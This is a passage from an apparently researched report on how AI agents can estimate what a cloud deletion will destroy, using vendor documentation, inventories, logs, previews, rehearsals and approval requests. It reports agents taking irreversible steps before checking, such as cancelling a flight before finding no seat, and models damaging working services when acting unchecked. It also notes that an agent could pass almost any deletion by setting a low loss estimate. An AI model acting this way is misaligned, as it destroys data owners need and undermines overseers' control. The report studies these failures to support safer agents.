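In *Agent-Diff*, the model's instructions already included the documentation. Here, the agents had to search for it, and ServiceNow's runs to about 61,000 pages. Sonnet 4.6 probably did worse on ServiceNow because it used much of its limited number of tool calls on searching and reading. Its gain on ERPNext is small enough to be chance. If the gain is real, it may be because ERPNext is less common, so the model knew less about it beforehand. The way each vendor organizes its pages may also matter, and Bechard and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

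An agent still needs to read the documentation before a deletion, because an unexpected cascade causes no error. Documentation adds little when an agent can learn the same thing from error messages, as it could in most of these tasks. If it sent a request to the wrong address, the platform returned an error, and the agent tried another address.

Even in this benchmark, an action could return a success message without having any effect. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, a feature it calls impersonation. The agents found what looked like the right API call and received the standard success code, but nothing changed because the feature depends on browser cookies. None of the command-line agents worked this out, and they scored 0% on these tasks.

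### Missing facts that cause no error

Huang's fault-repair benchmark, which has 20 tools and 344 tasks, shows how often an agent gets no warning that it has misunderstood a tool. Each tool's documentation contains one planted fault, usually a missing or misleading explanation of an unusual rule.

GPT-5.6-luna, the weaker of two models, gave a wrong answer in 1,597 of 2,644 sessions. In 54% of those, no tool rejected a call, and the model neither refused nor retried anything. The same was true of 50% of the 303 wrong answers from the stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. Suppose a tool returns prices in cents and its documentation doesn't mention the unit. An agent asked for a price in dollars makes one successful call and reports a figure 100 times too high, and nothing in the session record looks wrong.

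Agents are much better at recovering from errors they can see. Pysklo and colleagues found in *Agent-Diff* that more than half of the runs with a coding or formatting error still succeeded when the agent had the relevant documentation. A deletion with unexpected effects is more like a mistake that the tool doesn't report.

Leaving one warning out of a tool's description can make an AI agent perform much worse. In a widely used test for shopping assistants, the description of an order lookup tool warns that order numbers begin with "#". With complete documentation, the model needed no more than the ideal number of calls. When Huang removed the warning and its example, the number rose to 17.4 times the ideal, counting each wrong answer as 25 calls.

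Huang also tested whether AI models could repair the faulty documentation. A method that used only the tool's formal definition, including its parameter names, recovered 1% of the lost performance. One that used the records of all the training sessions recovered 33%, and a version that also used information about which answers were correct recovered 58%.

An agent that studies the format of a delete request more carefully still won't learn whether, or for how long, the deleted data can be restored. Records of past deletions would help only if someone had noted what each one removed.

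Huang chose rules that a competent engineer wouldn't guess and preferred faults that were likely to cause no error, so the 54% isn't an estimate for ordinary documentation. Complete documentation also helps less as models improve, since GPT-5.6-sol could already use four of the 20 tools without it. But the faults resemble deletion rules such as GitHub's on collaborators' forks, which few people would guess and cause no error.

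### How these benchmarks treat deletions

None of these benchmarks tests container deletion separately. In *Agent-Diff*, 26% of the tasks involve deleting something, and a task fails if the agent causes any change that the task's author didn't list as expected or tell the checker to ignore. This is a good way to catch side effects, but only if the replica reproduces them.

Pysklo and colleagues describe a deletion mathematically as removing one item from the service's data:

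S → S \ {x}

Here S is everything stored in the service and x is the deleted item. The paper also treats internal side effects as irrelevant, giving notifications, analytics and caching as examples. It doesn't list cascades among them, but the formula doesn't account for cascades either. Suppose an agent deletes a Box folder that contains 50 files. If the replica followed the formula exactly, it would remove only the folder, and the checker would find one missing item. If the replica also removed the files, the checker would find 51. The formula alone doesn't show which the replica does.

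The command-line benchmark includes ten deletion tasks on ERPNext. Its checks confirm that the requested change happened but don't test whether anything else changed. Bechard and colleagues separately reviewed the requests their agents sent and found that unintended changes were rare. But that review would miss a cascade, because the agent sends only one request, for the deletion it was asked to make.

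The prediction test by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to measuring what an agent can know before it deletes something, because the model has to list the effects in advance. To measure this, the test would need to include containers with known contents, report scores for deletions separately, and count the items the model failed to mention.

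## What can an agent conclude from documentation alone?

An agent can learn from a vendor's documentation which types of resource a deletion removes, but not what a particular container holds or what depends on it. For example, it can learn from Google Cloud's shutdown guide that shutting down a project also deletes its storage buckets, but not how many buckets the project has or whether another team's website loads images from one of them.

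How much the agent can conclude about a particular effect depends on whether the vendor lists it, rules it out or doesn't mention it.

The listed effects are a lower bound on what a deletion affects. If the project's inventory shows two buckets, the agent should expect to lose at least those two and everything in them. Even Google Cloud's phrase "all its resources" leaves out things outside the project, such as a backup program that depends on the project's service account.

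When documentation says that a deletion leaves something in place, that applies only to the call it describes. In Pub/Sub, programs send messages to a topic, and other programs collect them through subscriptions. According to Google Cloud's *Delete topics*, deleting a topic doesn't delete its subscriptions, and subscribers can still collect the messages already waiting. An agent can't conclude from this that the subscriptions would survive the shutdown of the whole project. Those in the same project wouldn't, because they are project resources too. Only subscriptions in other projects, which Google Cloud allows, could remain.

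A general statement can also be wrong for some containers. For example, Google Cloud's statement that shutting down a project stops all billing is wrong for projects with Oracle databases.

### When silence is evidence

Vendors don't mention most of the things that could go wrong, so an agent has to decide how much to infer from an omission. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use an example from the philosopher Douglas Walton. Someone wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. If the timetable doesn't list Hatfield, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there, because timetables normally list every stop. A travel article about the same route might leave out Hatfield for many other reasons.

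Many sources fall between the timetable and the article. In another of Hahn and colleagues' examples, the organizer of a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". Smith is almost certainly coming if everyone has replied, but if nobody has, the organizer's remark is no evidence that he is.

An agent therefore needs a rough estimate of what share of a deletion's real effects this kind of page usually lists. Suppose that, before reading the vendor's page, an agent sees a 20% chance that deleting a user also deletes a team's calendar, and the page doesn't mention calendars. Out of 1,000 possible effects like this one, 200 would be real. If such pages list 60% of real effects, they would leave out 80 of those 200, along with the 800 that aren't real. Of the 880 unmentioned effects, 80 would be real, so the chance that the calendar is deleted falls from 20% to about 9%.

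With c as the share of real effects that such pages name, the general formula is:

P(real, if not mentioned) = 0.2 × (1 − c) / (0.2 × (1 − c) + 0.8)

| Share of real effects named | Unmentioned effects that are real, out of all unmentioned | Chance that an unmentioned effect is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 of 980 | 18% |
| 60% | 80 of 880 | 9% |
| 90% | 20 of 820 | 2% |

The 20% and the three shares are illustrative, and the formula assumes that vendors never list an effect that isn't real. In the earlier comparison of five deletion calls, the endpoint pages listed 5 of 15 effects, which would leave a 14% chance that an unlisted effect is real. The true chance is probably higher, because the comparison could include only effects that somebody had documented somewhere.

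The formula covers one effect at a time, but a deletion can have many. If ten unmentioned effects are possible, each with an independent 9% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 61%. If the pages name 90% of real effects, that chance is still 22%.

The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence if the agent hasn't searched the documentation properly. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin with no bear tracks in the snow around it, which is evidence that no bear has visited recently, but only for someone who has looked outside. An agent that has read only the endpoint page shouldn't conclude much from finding no warning there, because the vendor may have put it in the administrator guide.

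Stephens adds that missing tracks are no evidence if a friend at the cabin always covers them up. Similarly, Google's shutdown guide doesn't mention effects on other projects at all, so c is zero for those effects and reading the guide leaves the 20% unchanged.

A page may also omit an effect because its writer didn't know about it. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 people what to conclude when a politician ignores a question about whether a tax reform worked. People drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister than when it was a junior politician, who might not know the answer. The writer of Google Cloud's page about projects may likewise not know every product's recovery period, because each product can set its own.

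Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, adopt the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's condition that a source's silence supports a conclusion only if enough time has passed for the source to report the news. Google Cloud last updated its description of data deletion in May 2024 and warns there that its systems may change. An agent can't conclude anything from that page's silence about a product that Google launched in 2026.

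### The shortest recovery window

A project's 30-day recovery window is an upper limit for most of what it contains. An agent can count on only the shortest recovery window among the resources that matter.

If a bucket has soft delete enabled, Google keeps it after the project is shut down for the bucket's soft delete period or the project's 30-day recovery window, whichever is shorter. The soft delete period is 7 days by default, and customers can set it to anything from 7 to 90 days or turn soft delete off. Google therefore keeps a bucket set to 90 days for 30 days, and one with the default setting for 7. If soft delete is off, Google might delete the bucket immediately.

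Resources that nobody needs don't affect the time available to undo a deletion. For example, Google recommends turning off soft delete for buckets of temporary files to save money. Such a bucket might disappear at once, but the company's photographs can still be recovered for just as long.

The window also has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake and act on it. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* (2024) mentions going beyond 7 days for very large buckets. A company that checks a system only once a month could miss even a 30-day window.

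An agent can sometimes lengthen the shortest recovery window before it deletes anything. It could set soft delete to 30 days on each important bucket, wait up to 30 seconds for the change to take effect, and then shut down the project. According to Google's rule, those buckets should stay recoverable for as long as the project does. Changing the setting after the shutdown would be too late, because a new period applies only to later deletions.

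### A sample project on day 10

Suppose an agent shuts down a Google Cloud project that looks abandoned. It contains three virtual machines, two buckets with the default soft delete setting, four Pub/Sub topics and a service account. A billing program in another project signs in with a key for that service account. Ten days later, the finance team notices that no invoices have gone out.

The project may have had no lien to block the shutdown. Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources* describes an automatic lien for projects whose service accounts can be attached to resources in other projects, but the billing program only uses a key.

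| Resource | What Google Cloud documents | Situation on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 virtual machines | Most resources are recoverable for 30 days | Probably recoverable, but someone may have to restart them |
| 2 buckets | The shorter of 7 and 30 days | Permanently deleted |
| 4 topics | Possibly deleted before 30 days, with no figure | Unknown |
| 1 service account | 30 days when deleted by itself | Probably recoverable |

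The project is still within its 30 days, but the agent can expect to recover only four of the project's ten resources. Before the shutdown, the agent should have told the owner that full recovery would be possible for at most 7 days, and that the topics might disappear sooner.

Arine described a similar loss in *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*. Arine's team deleted a project they had decided was no longer in use. Two weeks later, they discovered that a bucket in it had been serving images over the web. Arine restored the project and reconnected billing, and recovered some resources but not the bucket.

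The three virtual machines in the sample might not all restart either. Google Cloud warns in its guide to restarting services that machines with local SSDs (fast disks inside the physical server) can't be restarted. An agent can't tell from the documentation whether any of the three has a local SSD.

If the topics are gone, the agent can create new ones with the same names. That might not reconnect subscriptions in other projects, because Google Cloud changes a subscription's topic name to `_deleted-topic_` when somebody deletes its topic. Other teams might have to set up their subscriptions again.

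Creating a new service account with the same name as the deleted one would be a mistake. Google Cloud treats the new account as a separate identity without the old one's roles, and nobody can restore the old account until someone deletes the new one. Restoring the original should bring its roles back, but it won't send the invoices that the billing program missed.

Even a project restored within hours may not work fully. In *Cloud Run europe-west1 deployments failing with "Project has been deleted" after project restoration* (2026), a user reported that existing programs on Cloud Run, Google's service for running web applications, worked after a restoration, but new versions couldn't be deployed in one European region because Google's system still treated the project as deleted. The user found no warning about this in Cloud Run's troubleshooting guide. The problem may have been only a delay,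 since Google allows up to 36 hours for services to resume fully.

### Deciding whether to delete now

An agent doesn't need to be certain about every effect before it deletes something. It can compare what the company gains by deleting now with what it might lose:

Delete now only if B > p × L

B is the benefit of deleting now instead of waiting, p is the chance of an unlisted loss that waiting would prevent, and L is the harm from that loss that remains after any recovery.

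Suppose an apparently unused project costs $4 a day, and its creators would take two days to answer a question about it. Deleting it now rather than waiting for their answer saves $8. If there is a 9% chance that deletion causes a $5,000 loss the documentation doesn't list, the expected loss is $450, so the agent should ask first. Even if asking would prevent only half of such losses, it would avoid an expected loss of $225.

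Better documentation helps, but in this example an agent that has read an excellent page should still ask before deleting a project that might contain something worth $5,000. With B at $8 and the chances of 18%, 9% and 2% from the calculation on silence, immediate deletion is justified only if the possible loss is below about $44, $88 and $328 respectively.

The rule covers only unlisted losses. For listed losses, the agent can ask whether the person who requested the deletion wants them, and count any unwanted ones as harms.

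Waiting often does little harm because the agent can still delete the project tomorrow. If the project costs $2,000 a day, stopping the virtual machines may save most of that during a two-day wait and leave their ordinary disks in place. B is then only the extra amount that deletion would save. The agent should check for local SSDs before stopping anything.

Google Cloud recommends disabling a service account and watching for unintended consequences for at least 24 hours before deleting it. Disabling quickly cuts off access without destroying the account. It can also help when a key has leaked and leaving the account active would be dangerous.

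Disabling billing is not a safe way to pause a project. Google Cloud warns that if billing is disabled on a project for any reason, it might remove some services, and that nobody can recover them. The lost virtual machines that Odunsi described had left it uncertain whether disabling billing was safe.

Leaving a project alone can also be risky. By default, Pub/Sub deletes a subscription after 31 days of inactivity, according to Google Cloud's *General troubleshooting*. So an agent that decides to wait should ask its question promptly and set a date for the decision.

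### Would this stop routine administration?

Companies routinely create and delete containers, so an agent that asked for approval each time would be useless. People would also start approving its requests without reading them.

The rule doesn't require that, because many containers are worth little. Suppose a script creates a project every night, runs a test in it and then deletes it. Everything in the project came from the script, and repeating the test to replace it would cost $2. Even with a 9% chance of an unlisted loss, the expected loss is 18 cents. Asking a colleague might take up $10 of their time, which is part of B, so the agent should delete the project without asking.

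Deleting a more valuable container without asking can also be justified if the company understands such containers well. Suppose it has deleted 300 demonstration projects built from the same template without a known loss. The chance of a loss from the next deletion is then probably below 1%, provided that somebody would have noticed any earlier loss. If a loss would cost $500, the expected loss is less than $5, which is again below the cost of asking.

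The objection is stronger for old projects that nobody remembers, because the agent can't estimate what they are worth. If it has 40 of them to review, it can send the likely owners one list instead of 40 separate questions, so asking about each project takes little effort. However, some owners will have left the company.

The rule also depends on the agent's estimates, so an agent could make almost any deletion pass by choosing a low value for L. A company can limit this by setting some values itself, such as $10,000 for any project whose contents the agent can't list. It should be just as cautious about the agent's estimate of p, because the models in ServiceNow predicted few of the hidden changes.

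### Remembered and fetched documentation

A language model's training data may include a vendor's documentation, so an agent can plan a deletion from memory. But vendors keep editing their documentation after the model's training ends.

In June 2026, Google told customers that they couldn't use soft delete to restore a deleted project's buckets. By September, Google had replaced this statement with the rule about the shorter of the two windows. It is unclear whether Google changed the service or corrected the page.

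An agent that remembered the June version would be too pessimistic about recovery. Before a shutdown, this would do little harm because it would make the agent more careful. But after a mistaken shutdown, the agent might tell the owner on day 3 that the files were lost, when the owner still had four days to recover them.

Old information can also make an agent too optimistic. In June, Google Cloud warned in its project guide that buckets might disappear after 7 days, but did not mention that buckets without soft delete might disappear immediately. An agent that remembered only that version could expect to have a week to restore any bucket.

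Recovery instructions change as well. When Google Cloud introduced soft delete in 2024, it told customers to contact the company for help recreating a deleted bucket. Customers can now restore one themselves. The web console can restore the bucket and its files together, but the API restores an empty bucket first, and the files need a separate request. An agent that doesn't remember the second request might see the empty bucket and report that the files were gone.

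Not remembering a warning about backups is weaker evidence that none exists than reading the vendor's documentation and not finding one. An agent relying on memory hasn't checked the page, and the model may have missed or forgotten a warning that the vendor did publish.

Fetching the current page is often easy. Railway publishes an index of its documentation, and an agent can get a plain-text version of any page by adding `.md` to its address. Railway also offers all its documentation in one file, but loading it could distract the agent with irrelevant pages, which seem to have distracted some models in *Agent-Diff*.

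A freshly fetched page can still be out of date. In August 2026, the soft delete page on Google's Chinese documentation site had the new layout but still had the old rule that buckets can't be restored after their project is deleted. An agent that judged the page by its appearance or download time would have thought it was current. Comparing it with the main site would be a better check, at least after the main site had the new rule.

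Fetching the documentation gives the agent exact wording to quote to the owner, who may notice that a general rule doesn't fit this project. But it doesn't fill gaps in the documentation, correct a vendor's mistakes or show whether the agent has selected the right project.

If two versions of the documentation differ on recovery and the agent can't tell which is right, it should assume the shorter recovery window before deleting anything. After a mistaken deletion, it should try to restore the data even if that is impossible according to one version, because a failed attempt usually does little harm.

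## What other evidence can an agent gather before deleting?

If the documentation doesn't cover something, an agent has to inspect the container, check what has been using it, or see what stops working when somebody switches it off.

### An inventory of the container

On Google Cloud, an agent can list most of a project's contents with Cloud Asset Inventory, a service that records the name, type and settings of each resource. The command is:

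`gcloud asset list --project=PROJECT_ID --content-type=resource`

Without the last option, according to Google Cloud, the reply gives little more than each resource's name, when it last changed, and which project, folder and organization it belongs to. The option adds each resource's settings. For a virtual machine, these include each disk's type, so the agent can check for local SSDs before it stops anything. For a bucket, they should include the soft delete period.

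The inventory can be out of date. Most changes appear within minutes, but Google Cloud's *Asset types* lists services that it synchronizes only every seven hours, including Cloud SQL, which runs databases, and Secret Manager, which stores passwords. A database a colleague created at 9:00 might not appear until 16:00, or later if a synchronization fails. Google Cloud also warns that the inventory can occasionally miss an update. Before deleting, an agent should also list the most valuable kinds of resource, such as databases, through their own services.

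Missing permissions can shorten the list too. Google Cloud's *Roles and permissions* explains that an administrator can let someone list every type of resource or only some. An agent with only `cloudasset.assets.listComputeDisks` could list a project's disks but not its buckets. It should report which types it could check, because "no buckets found" could otherwise mean it lacked permission to look.

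A company can keep an agent from deleting anything by giving its account only roles that allow reading. A scope also limits what a program can do with a sign-in, but it may be too broad to prevent deletion. In *Is there a way to invoke the Cloud Assets API*, a post on Google Cloud's forum, a user complained that the inventory requires a scope that also covers deleting data. The account's roles still apply under that scope.

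A project's inventory doesn't include the people and programs outside the project that rely on it. An agent can find some of them by searching permissions across the organization. If a service account in the project has permission to read another project's data for nightly backups, the search should find that permission, although search results can be about 36 hours out of date. The agent needs organization-wide access to run this search, and a cautious administrator may not want to grant it. Cloud Asset Inventory can also list relationships between resources, such as which machine uses which disk, but only for customers with certain other Google products. Neither method would find a website that links to an image in the project's bucket.

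For a Google Workspace user, the equivalent is a list of the Drive files they own. It shows what the company would lose from Drive, and the sharing settings give some idea of who would notice. But it leaves out the user's secondary calendars, YouTube videos and Google Play apps, so the agent has to check those separately. To get the full list, the agent also needs an administrator's access or the user's own, since a colleague's login would show only the files shared with that colleague.

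### Activity and access logs

An access log records who requested what and when, so it can reveal users outside the container. If somebody had turned on logging for the bucket, the team that lost its website's images after deleting a supposedly unused project might have found thousands of requests for those images.

A record of changes is weak evidence of whether a resource is in use. Cloud Asset Inventory keeps up to 35 days of history on when resources were created, updated or deleted, but a bucket of images can have thousands of viewers a day without anyone changing its settings.

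Logs can also miss activity that recurs at intervals longer than the period they cover. A 35-day log will include the latest run of a monthly job, but it has about a 38% chance of including that of a quarterly job and about a 10% chance for a yearly one. Google's change risk recommendations, which rely on 30 days of activity, have the same weakness.

Activity doesn't prove that anyone needs a container, either. Security scanners and scheduled backups keep running in abandoned projects, and the agent's own inventory requests may appear in the log. The agent should find out who or what made each request instead of counting requests. For example, a departed employee's last sign-in date might show that the person has stopped using the account, but it wouldn't show whether an office scanner still sends documents through it.

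Reading these logs usually requires extra permission, which a company may reasonably refuse because the logs show what its employees have been doing. If it does, the agent can ask an administrator a narrow question, such as which programs have used the account in the past month.

### Preview requests

Some APIs let a caller test a request without carrying it out. Google's *Welcome to the AIP Newsletter* (2020) introduced AIP-163, the company's guidance on this, and described such a test as a "dry run" that returns the result without making any changes. Its example is a request for new servers, which would affect the size and cost of a whole fleet and might have unexpected effects elsewhere. To request a dry run, the caller sets the `validate_only` field to true.

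Google doesn't require this field on every delete request. Its *Required change validation* describes an automated check that looks for the field only on "declarative-friendly" resources. These resources suit tools that work out the changes needed to reach a set-up the customer has described. A designer who wants an exception can switch off the check and leave a comment explaining why.

A dry run can also succeed without showing what a deletion would remove. According to Google, a standard delete call usually returns an empty reply. A dry run that returned the same reply would confirm only that the request was valid. An agent needs to know whether a dry run only checks the request or also reports its effects.

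| Request | Preview option | Documented result of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down a Google Cloud project | None documented | Not applicable |
| Delete a Google Workspace user | None documented | Not applicable |
| Delete a Microsoft 365 user | None documented | Not applicable |
| Delete an AlloyDB cluster (databases) | `validateOnly` | Permission checks and other validation |
| Delete a workstation cluster (programmers' cloud computers) | `validateOnly` | Validation and a "preview" of unspecified form |
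| Purge documents | `force` left false | A count and up to 100 names |
| Purge user events | `force` exists but doesn't work yet | Permanent deletion |

The first three requests are among the most destructive in the table. Google documents no preview for deleting Cloud projects or Workspace users, and Microsoft documents none for deleting Microsoft user accounts.

Google Cloud describes the preview option for AlloyDB only as a check of the request. If the preview also checks for child instances, an agent could leave `force` false and learn whether the cluster is empty, though not what it holds. For workstation clusters, Google Cloud says the same option will "preview the result", but the documented reply is only an Operation. An agent would have to try it to find out whether the preview lists any workstations.

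Google's *Criteria-based delete* sets a stricter rule for requests that delete large numbers of items matching a filter. If the caller leaves `force` unset, the service must return a count of the matching items and a sample of them, without deleting anything. Google suggests a sample of about 100, enough to catch obvious mistakes. For purging documents, Google Cloud's *Class PurgeDocumentsResponse (0.13.12)* specifies a random sample of up to 100 document names.

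A random sample will usually reveal a badly wrong filter but can easily miss a few valuable items. Suppose a filter matches 10,000 documents, including 100 contracts the company needs. A random sample of 100 documents has about a 63% chance of including at least one contract. If there are only ten contracts, the chance falls to about 10%. The agent also has to recognize a contract from its name.

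Google Cloud warns that requests to purge user events (records of what visitors did on a website) don't support `force` yet and permanently delete every event they can purge. An agent that knew Google's general rule might leave `force` false, expecting only a count, and delete up to 30 days of events, the most one request can cover. It should first list the matching events, as Google Cloud recommends, and try a preview option on a real container only after checking that the call supports it.

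Google offers a much better preview for moving a project than for deleting one. The command `gcloud asset analyze-move`, described in Google Cloud's *Analyze project move*, returns warnings and blockers from several services without moving anything. If the caller lacks permission to read the firewall rules, for example, that part of the report shows an error and the rest still appears. Google Cloud calls the analysis "best effort" and notes that settings can change before the move. The analysis mainly covers policies that the project inherits, so it would be a poor substitute for a deletion report, but a deletion report in the same format would be very useful to an agent. Salesforce's describe call is closer to such a report because it covers deletion.

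### Rehearsing the deletion

If the vendor offers no preview, the agent can create a test container with one item of each kind, delete it and see what happens. For Google Workspace, an administrator could create two test users, each with an email, a Drive file shared with a third test account, a secondary calendar and a YouTube video. The agent would delete both users with the API call it plans to use on the real account, restore one after a few days and leave the other deleted for more than 20 days.

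This could answer questions that Google's guide doesn't, such as whether secondary calendars survive and whether a restored user gets their YouTube videos back. The third test account would show what colleagues lose immediately.

Test results should carry over best for behavior that is the same for every customer, such as what the call returns and whether it fails when the container has contents. They may not carry over between types of organization. For instance, a test in a team that has verified only an email address would show what happens when Google turns a work account into a personal one, not when it deletes an account.

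Because purges can be delayed until the recovery window ends, the rehearsal has to run for the whole window. It therefore suits a company that deletes accounts every month better than one that needs an answer today.

The customer's settings can also change the result. A new test bucket will normally have 7 days of soft delete, but someone may have turned it off for the real bucket. A test record in Salesforce won't behave like the real record unless the test system has the same triggers. The agent should therefore copy the real container's settings as closely as it can. Even then, the rehearsal won't show who depends on the real container, because nothing outside depends on the test one. The agent should also use a login that has no access to production, so that a mistyped name can't delete anything there.

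In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a faster kind of rehearsal. An AI model proposed repairs for a faulty web application, such as restarting a service, and their system, GuardedAct, tried each one in a simplified replica. GuardedAct then carried out low-risk repairs automatically and referred the others to a human. The model damaged 25.6% of the services that had been working when it acted directly, compared with 5.2% when it used GuardedAct. Testing in the replica added about 8 seconds per action.

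The replica accounts for only part of the reduction in damage. Restricting the model to five kinds of repair, without any simulation, had already reduced the damage to 14.2%, and GuardedAct referred 35% of actions to a human. None of the repairs was a deletion. The simulation also covered only 60 seconds and assumed a complete map of which services depend on each other, so it would miss a purge on day 20 or an unrecorded dependency.

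GuardedAct's rule for acting without a human would be risky for deletions. It calculates:

confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the estimated damage from an action, Bmax is the largest estimate among the actions under consideration, and r ranges from 0 for an irreversible action to 1 for an easily reversible one. GuardedAct proceeds if the resulting confidence is at least 0.6. Suppose a permanent deletion has an r of 0 and a damage score of 10. If it is the only proposal, the confidence is 0 and a human decides. If the model also proposes an action with a damage score of 30, the confidence in the deletion rises to 0.67 and it goes ahead, although it is no less harmful. A fixed limit on damage would avoid this.

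### Taking a reversible step first

An agent can often suspend a user, disable a service account or stop a virtual machine, and then wait to see whether anything breaks. This can reveal people or programs that depend on it but aren't listed in any inventory. If the agent disabled the service account in the sample project, the billing program in the other project would fail the next time it tried to sign in, and the agent could restore its access at once.

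The wait has to be long enough for the least frequent important job to run. About 35 days would cover monthly invoices, but not annual accounts. Some failures also go unnoticed. For example, people don't miss a nightly backup until they need it, so the agent should look for failed sign-ins and error messages as well as waiting for complaints.

A reversible step can show only whether anyone needs what it switches off. Colleagues can normally still open the files that a suspended Google Workspace user shared with them, so a month without complaints doesn't show that nobody needs those files. To test that, the agent would have to record who has access and then temporarily stop sharing the files.

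Some steps that sound milder than deletion also delete things. In a Google Workspace team that has verified only an email address, an administrator can "remove" a user instead of deleting them, but Google then deletes the user's secondary calendars. On GitHub, removing someone's access to a private repository can delete their fork. Removing a Microsoft 365 licence starts a 30-day countdown to the loss of the mailbox, and disabling billing on a Google Cloud project can permanently remove resources. An agent needs to read about these steps as carefully as it would about a deletion.

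Soft delete can serve as the reversible step if nobody empties the bin early. If a service follows Google's rule that expunging needs its own permission, a company can let an agent soft-delete things but not expunge them.

### What to put in a request for approval

Agents don't reliably stop when they should, even when the evidence is available. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. A model earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%.

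Some agents took an irreversible step and only then noticed a reason not to, though newer models may do better. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then discovered that no suitable seat existed. Before an agent sends any request that changes something, it should finish its checks and then ask a person who knows the container.

The software around the agent may not require anyone to confirm a deletion. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that 90% of the destructive tools in a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the official list of MCP servers had no confirmation step of their own. The paper also paired a sample of such tools with 25 open-source applications that run agents. By default, 60.7% of the pairs enforced no human approval, though adding seven closed-source applications lowered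 this to 47.5%. Whoever sets up an agent should therefore turn on approval in the application and test it with a harmless deletion.

A request such as "Delete project booking-test-7?" gives the approver almost nothing to check. For the sample project with three virtual machines and two buckets, a useful request might read:

> **Proposed action:** Shut down the Google Cloud project booking-test-7.
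>
> **Contents found:** 3 virtual machines, 2 buckets with about 40,000 images, 4 Pub/Sub topics and 1 service account. This login can't list databases, so the project may also contain some.
>
> **Documented effects:** Everything in the project stops working immediately. Google later deletes it permanently.
>
> **Unknown:** Something outside the project has used the service account's key three times in the last 90 days. Other projects may also receive messages from the topics.
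>
> **Recovery:** Full recovery is possible for 7 days at most. The topics may disappear sooner.
>
> **Alternative:** Disable the service account for 35 days before deciding.

An approver in the finance team might recognize three uses in 90 days as the monthly invoices. They might also notice from the number of images that the agent has picked the wrong project, which a general warning wouldn't show them, as HTTPie's founder discovered.

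If a project has 4,000 resources, the agent's request for approval should list the most valuable and surprising ones first and attach the full list. The agent should also ask somebody who might know about anything it can't identify, since a manager can approve a deletion without knowing what the topics are for. The approval covers only the contents listed in the request, so if the agent finds a new database just before the deletion, it should ask again.

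### Deleting a departed employee's account

The procedure below is for a Google Workspace organization that has verified its domain. A company on Microsoft 365 can follow much the same order, but it should block the employee's sign-in instead of removing the licence, and use the separate deadlines for the mailbox and OneDrive.

1. **Ask the employee to hand things over before the last day.** Only they may be able to transfer their Google Play apps, and Google also suggests asking them to transfer group calendars. Brand accounts, which a company might use for its YouTube channel, need a new owner if the employee is the only one. The company can also let the employee download personal data.
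2. **Confirm the person and the account.** Check with the personnel department that the employee has left. Look up the address in the request and compare the name, main address and ID, because the address could be an alias for somebody else's account.
3. **Ask the legal team whether the company must keep the data.** Check for Vault holds and retention rules as well. If the data has to stay, archive the account and don't delete it.
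4. **Suspend the account.** Reset its sign-in cookies and revoke its security keys. Google also recommends wiping the user's mobile devices, but that is a deletion too, so first check that they hold nothing the company needs.
5. **List what the account owns.** Cover mail, Drive files, calendars, Data Studio reports, Classroom classes, YouTube videos, apps and Google Cloud projects. Look for scripts and devices that sign in as the employee.
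6. **Transfer what the company needs.** Put a team's files in a shared drive where possible, so that the next departure doesn't affect them. Transfer secondary calendars now, because nobody can do so after the deletion. Ask the new owners to open some of the files and to search for any that have no folder.
7. **Wait for at least one monthly cycle.** Look for failed sign-ins during that time, and set a date for the decision.
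8. **Ask the employee's manager for approval.** List what has a new owner, what will disappear and what is still unknown. Give 20 days as the longest possible recovery window, and warn that some data may not come back even within it.
9. **Repeat the checks, then delete the account.** Confirm the account's ID, the holds and the list of contents on the same day. If a transfer is still unfinished, wait, because the API call has no option to transfer data.
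10. **Keep recovery possible for 20 days.** Don't give the email address to anyone else, and keep a licence free. Ask the manager and the new owners on day 10 whether anything is missing, which leaves ten days to restore the account and transfer it.
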